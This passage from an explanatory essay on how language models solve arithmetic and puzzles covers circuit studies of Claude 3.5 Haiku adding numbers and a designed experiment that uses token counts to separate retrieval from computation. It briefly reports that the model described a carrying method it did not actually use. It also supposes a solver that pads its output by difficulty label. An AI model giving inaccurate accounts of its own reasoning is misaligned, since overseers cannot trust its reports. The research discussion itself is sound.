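Circuit studies come closer to answering that question by tracing which parts of a model produce a particular answer. When researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths. One produced a rough total, near 92. The other used a stored fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two to get 95.

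Under the definitions used here, the model retrieved the last digit and computed the rest. It wrote no intermediate text, so its token count was zero for both. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Models, like people, can report their own strategy inaccurately.

To check the stored fact, the researchers used a text where the model had to predict the year 1995 and replaced the component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using that component to find the last digit.

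*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found similar components in Llama 3.1 8B, including neurons that respond to the last digit of a sum and others that respond to its tens digit. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence from several models that separate groups of neurons produce the different digits of an answer, and argues that this is structured computation, not just a collection of rules of thumb. Researchers still disagree about how general the mechanism is. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists other proposals, including pattern matching and geometric representations of numbers.

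These studies give more direct evidence than any pattern of response times or token counts, but they cover short problems that a model solves in one pass. A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens takes thousands of passes, and nobody has analyzed a whole trace in this way.

### Varying three things at once

A better-designed set of problems would help too. Suppose that a researcher gives a model small puzzles and asks only for the best first move, so every answer is equally short. The puzzles vary in three ways:

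- **Search depth:** the solver has to look either two or six moves ahead.
- **Familiarity:** the model has seen the puzzle and its answer either a hundred times in training or only once.
- **Apparent difficulty:** a label chosen at random calls the puzzle "easy" or "hard".

All the prompts are the same length, and the training examples contain no traces, so they can't teach the model how much to write. Four kinds of solver might then produce the following token counts, which are invented for illustration:

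| Depth | Familiar? | Label | Pure retrieval | General computation | Retrieval, then computation | Padding by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Easy | 100 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | 100 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | No | Easy | 200 | 300 | 350 | 200 |
| 2 | No | Hard | 200 | 300 | 350 | 600 |
| 6 | Yes | Easy | 100 | 700 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | Yes | Hard | 100 | 700 | 100 | 600 |
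| 6 | No | Easy | 200 | 700 | 750 | 200 |
| 6 | No | Hard | 200 | 700 | 750 | 600 |

The pure retriever writes more when an answer is harder to recall. The general solver writes 100 tokens plus 100 for each move of depth. The solver that computes as a fallback recalls familiar answers, but on unfamiliar puzzles it uses 50 tokens trying to recall the answer and then works it out. The padder recalls every answer and writes filler according to the label.

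In an ordinary benchmark, harder problems also tend to be rarer and to look harder, as in the first and last rows. Token counts rise between those rows for all four solvers, so the benchmark can't tell the solvers apart.

On familiar puzzles with an easy label, raising the depth from two to six increases only the general solver's token count, from 300 to 700. On unfamiliar puzzles with an easy label, it also increases the count for the solver with a fallback, from 350 to 750. An effect of depth that appears only on unfamiliar puzzles therefore indicates computation as a fallback. Changing only the label affects only the padder's count.

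Real results would be less tidy. If the solver with a fallback failed to recall 5% of familiar answers, its average on familiar puzzles would be:

- depth two: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 350 = 112.5 tokens
- depth six: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 750 = 132.5 tokens

The 20-token difference could look like a small effect of depth on every trial but come from a few very long traces, just as the 20 ms slope in adults could come from occasional counting. To check, the researcher would need to look at the individual trace lengths for a few very long ones among many short ones.

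Psychologists could run a similar experiment with alphabet arithmetic, varying the number of letters to count, the amount of practice and a misleading label. They could also require people to count in some blocks, then compare each person's time per letter in those blocks with their times when they choose how to answer.

### Which explanations would remain?

Labels are only one cue to difficulty. A model might have learned to estimate search depth from the arrangement of the pieces and to write filler in proportion. Its token counts would then match the general solver's in all eight rows, even if it recalled every answer. Stopping the traces early would help tell the two apart, because on deep, unfamiliar puzzles this model's forced answers should be right from the start, while the general solver's should improve as it writes more.

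A correct answer at the start could also come from a model that solves the puzzle in its first pass and then writes filler. To rule out recall, the researcher would have to add puzzles that the model had never seen, chosen at random from a range too large to memorize. If the model still answered correctly at once, it would be computing the answer without writing out the steps, and its token counts would not measure that computation.

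Equal practice doesn't guarantee equal ease of recall either. Deep puzzles might resemble one another more than shallow ones, so their answers might interfere with each other in memory. The pure retriever would then write more on deeper puzzles, even familiar ones with an easy label. The researcher could match the deep and shallow sets for similarity, but only as accurately as similarity can be measured.

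A solver might also adapt a plan from a similar puzzle. If deep puzzles contained more pieces, the matching that Nebel and Koehler studied would make response times and token counts rise with depth even without search. Using the same number of pieces at both depths would remove most of this effect, but not all of it, because a six-move plan may need more changes than a two-move plan.
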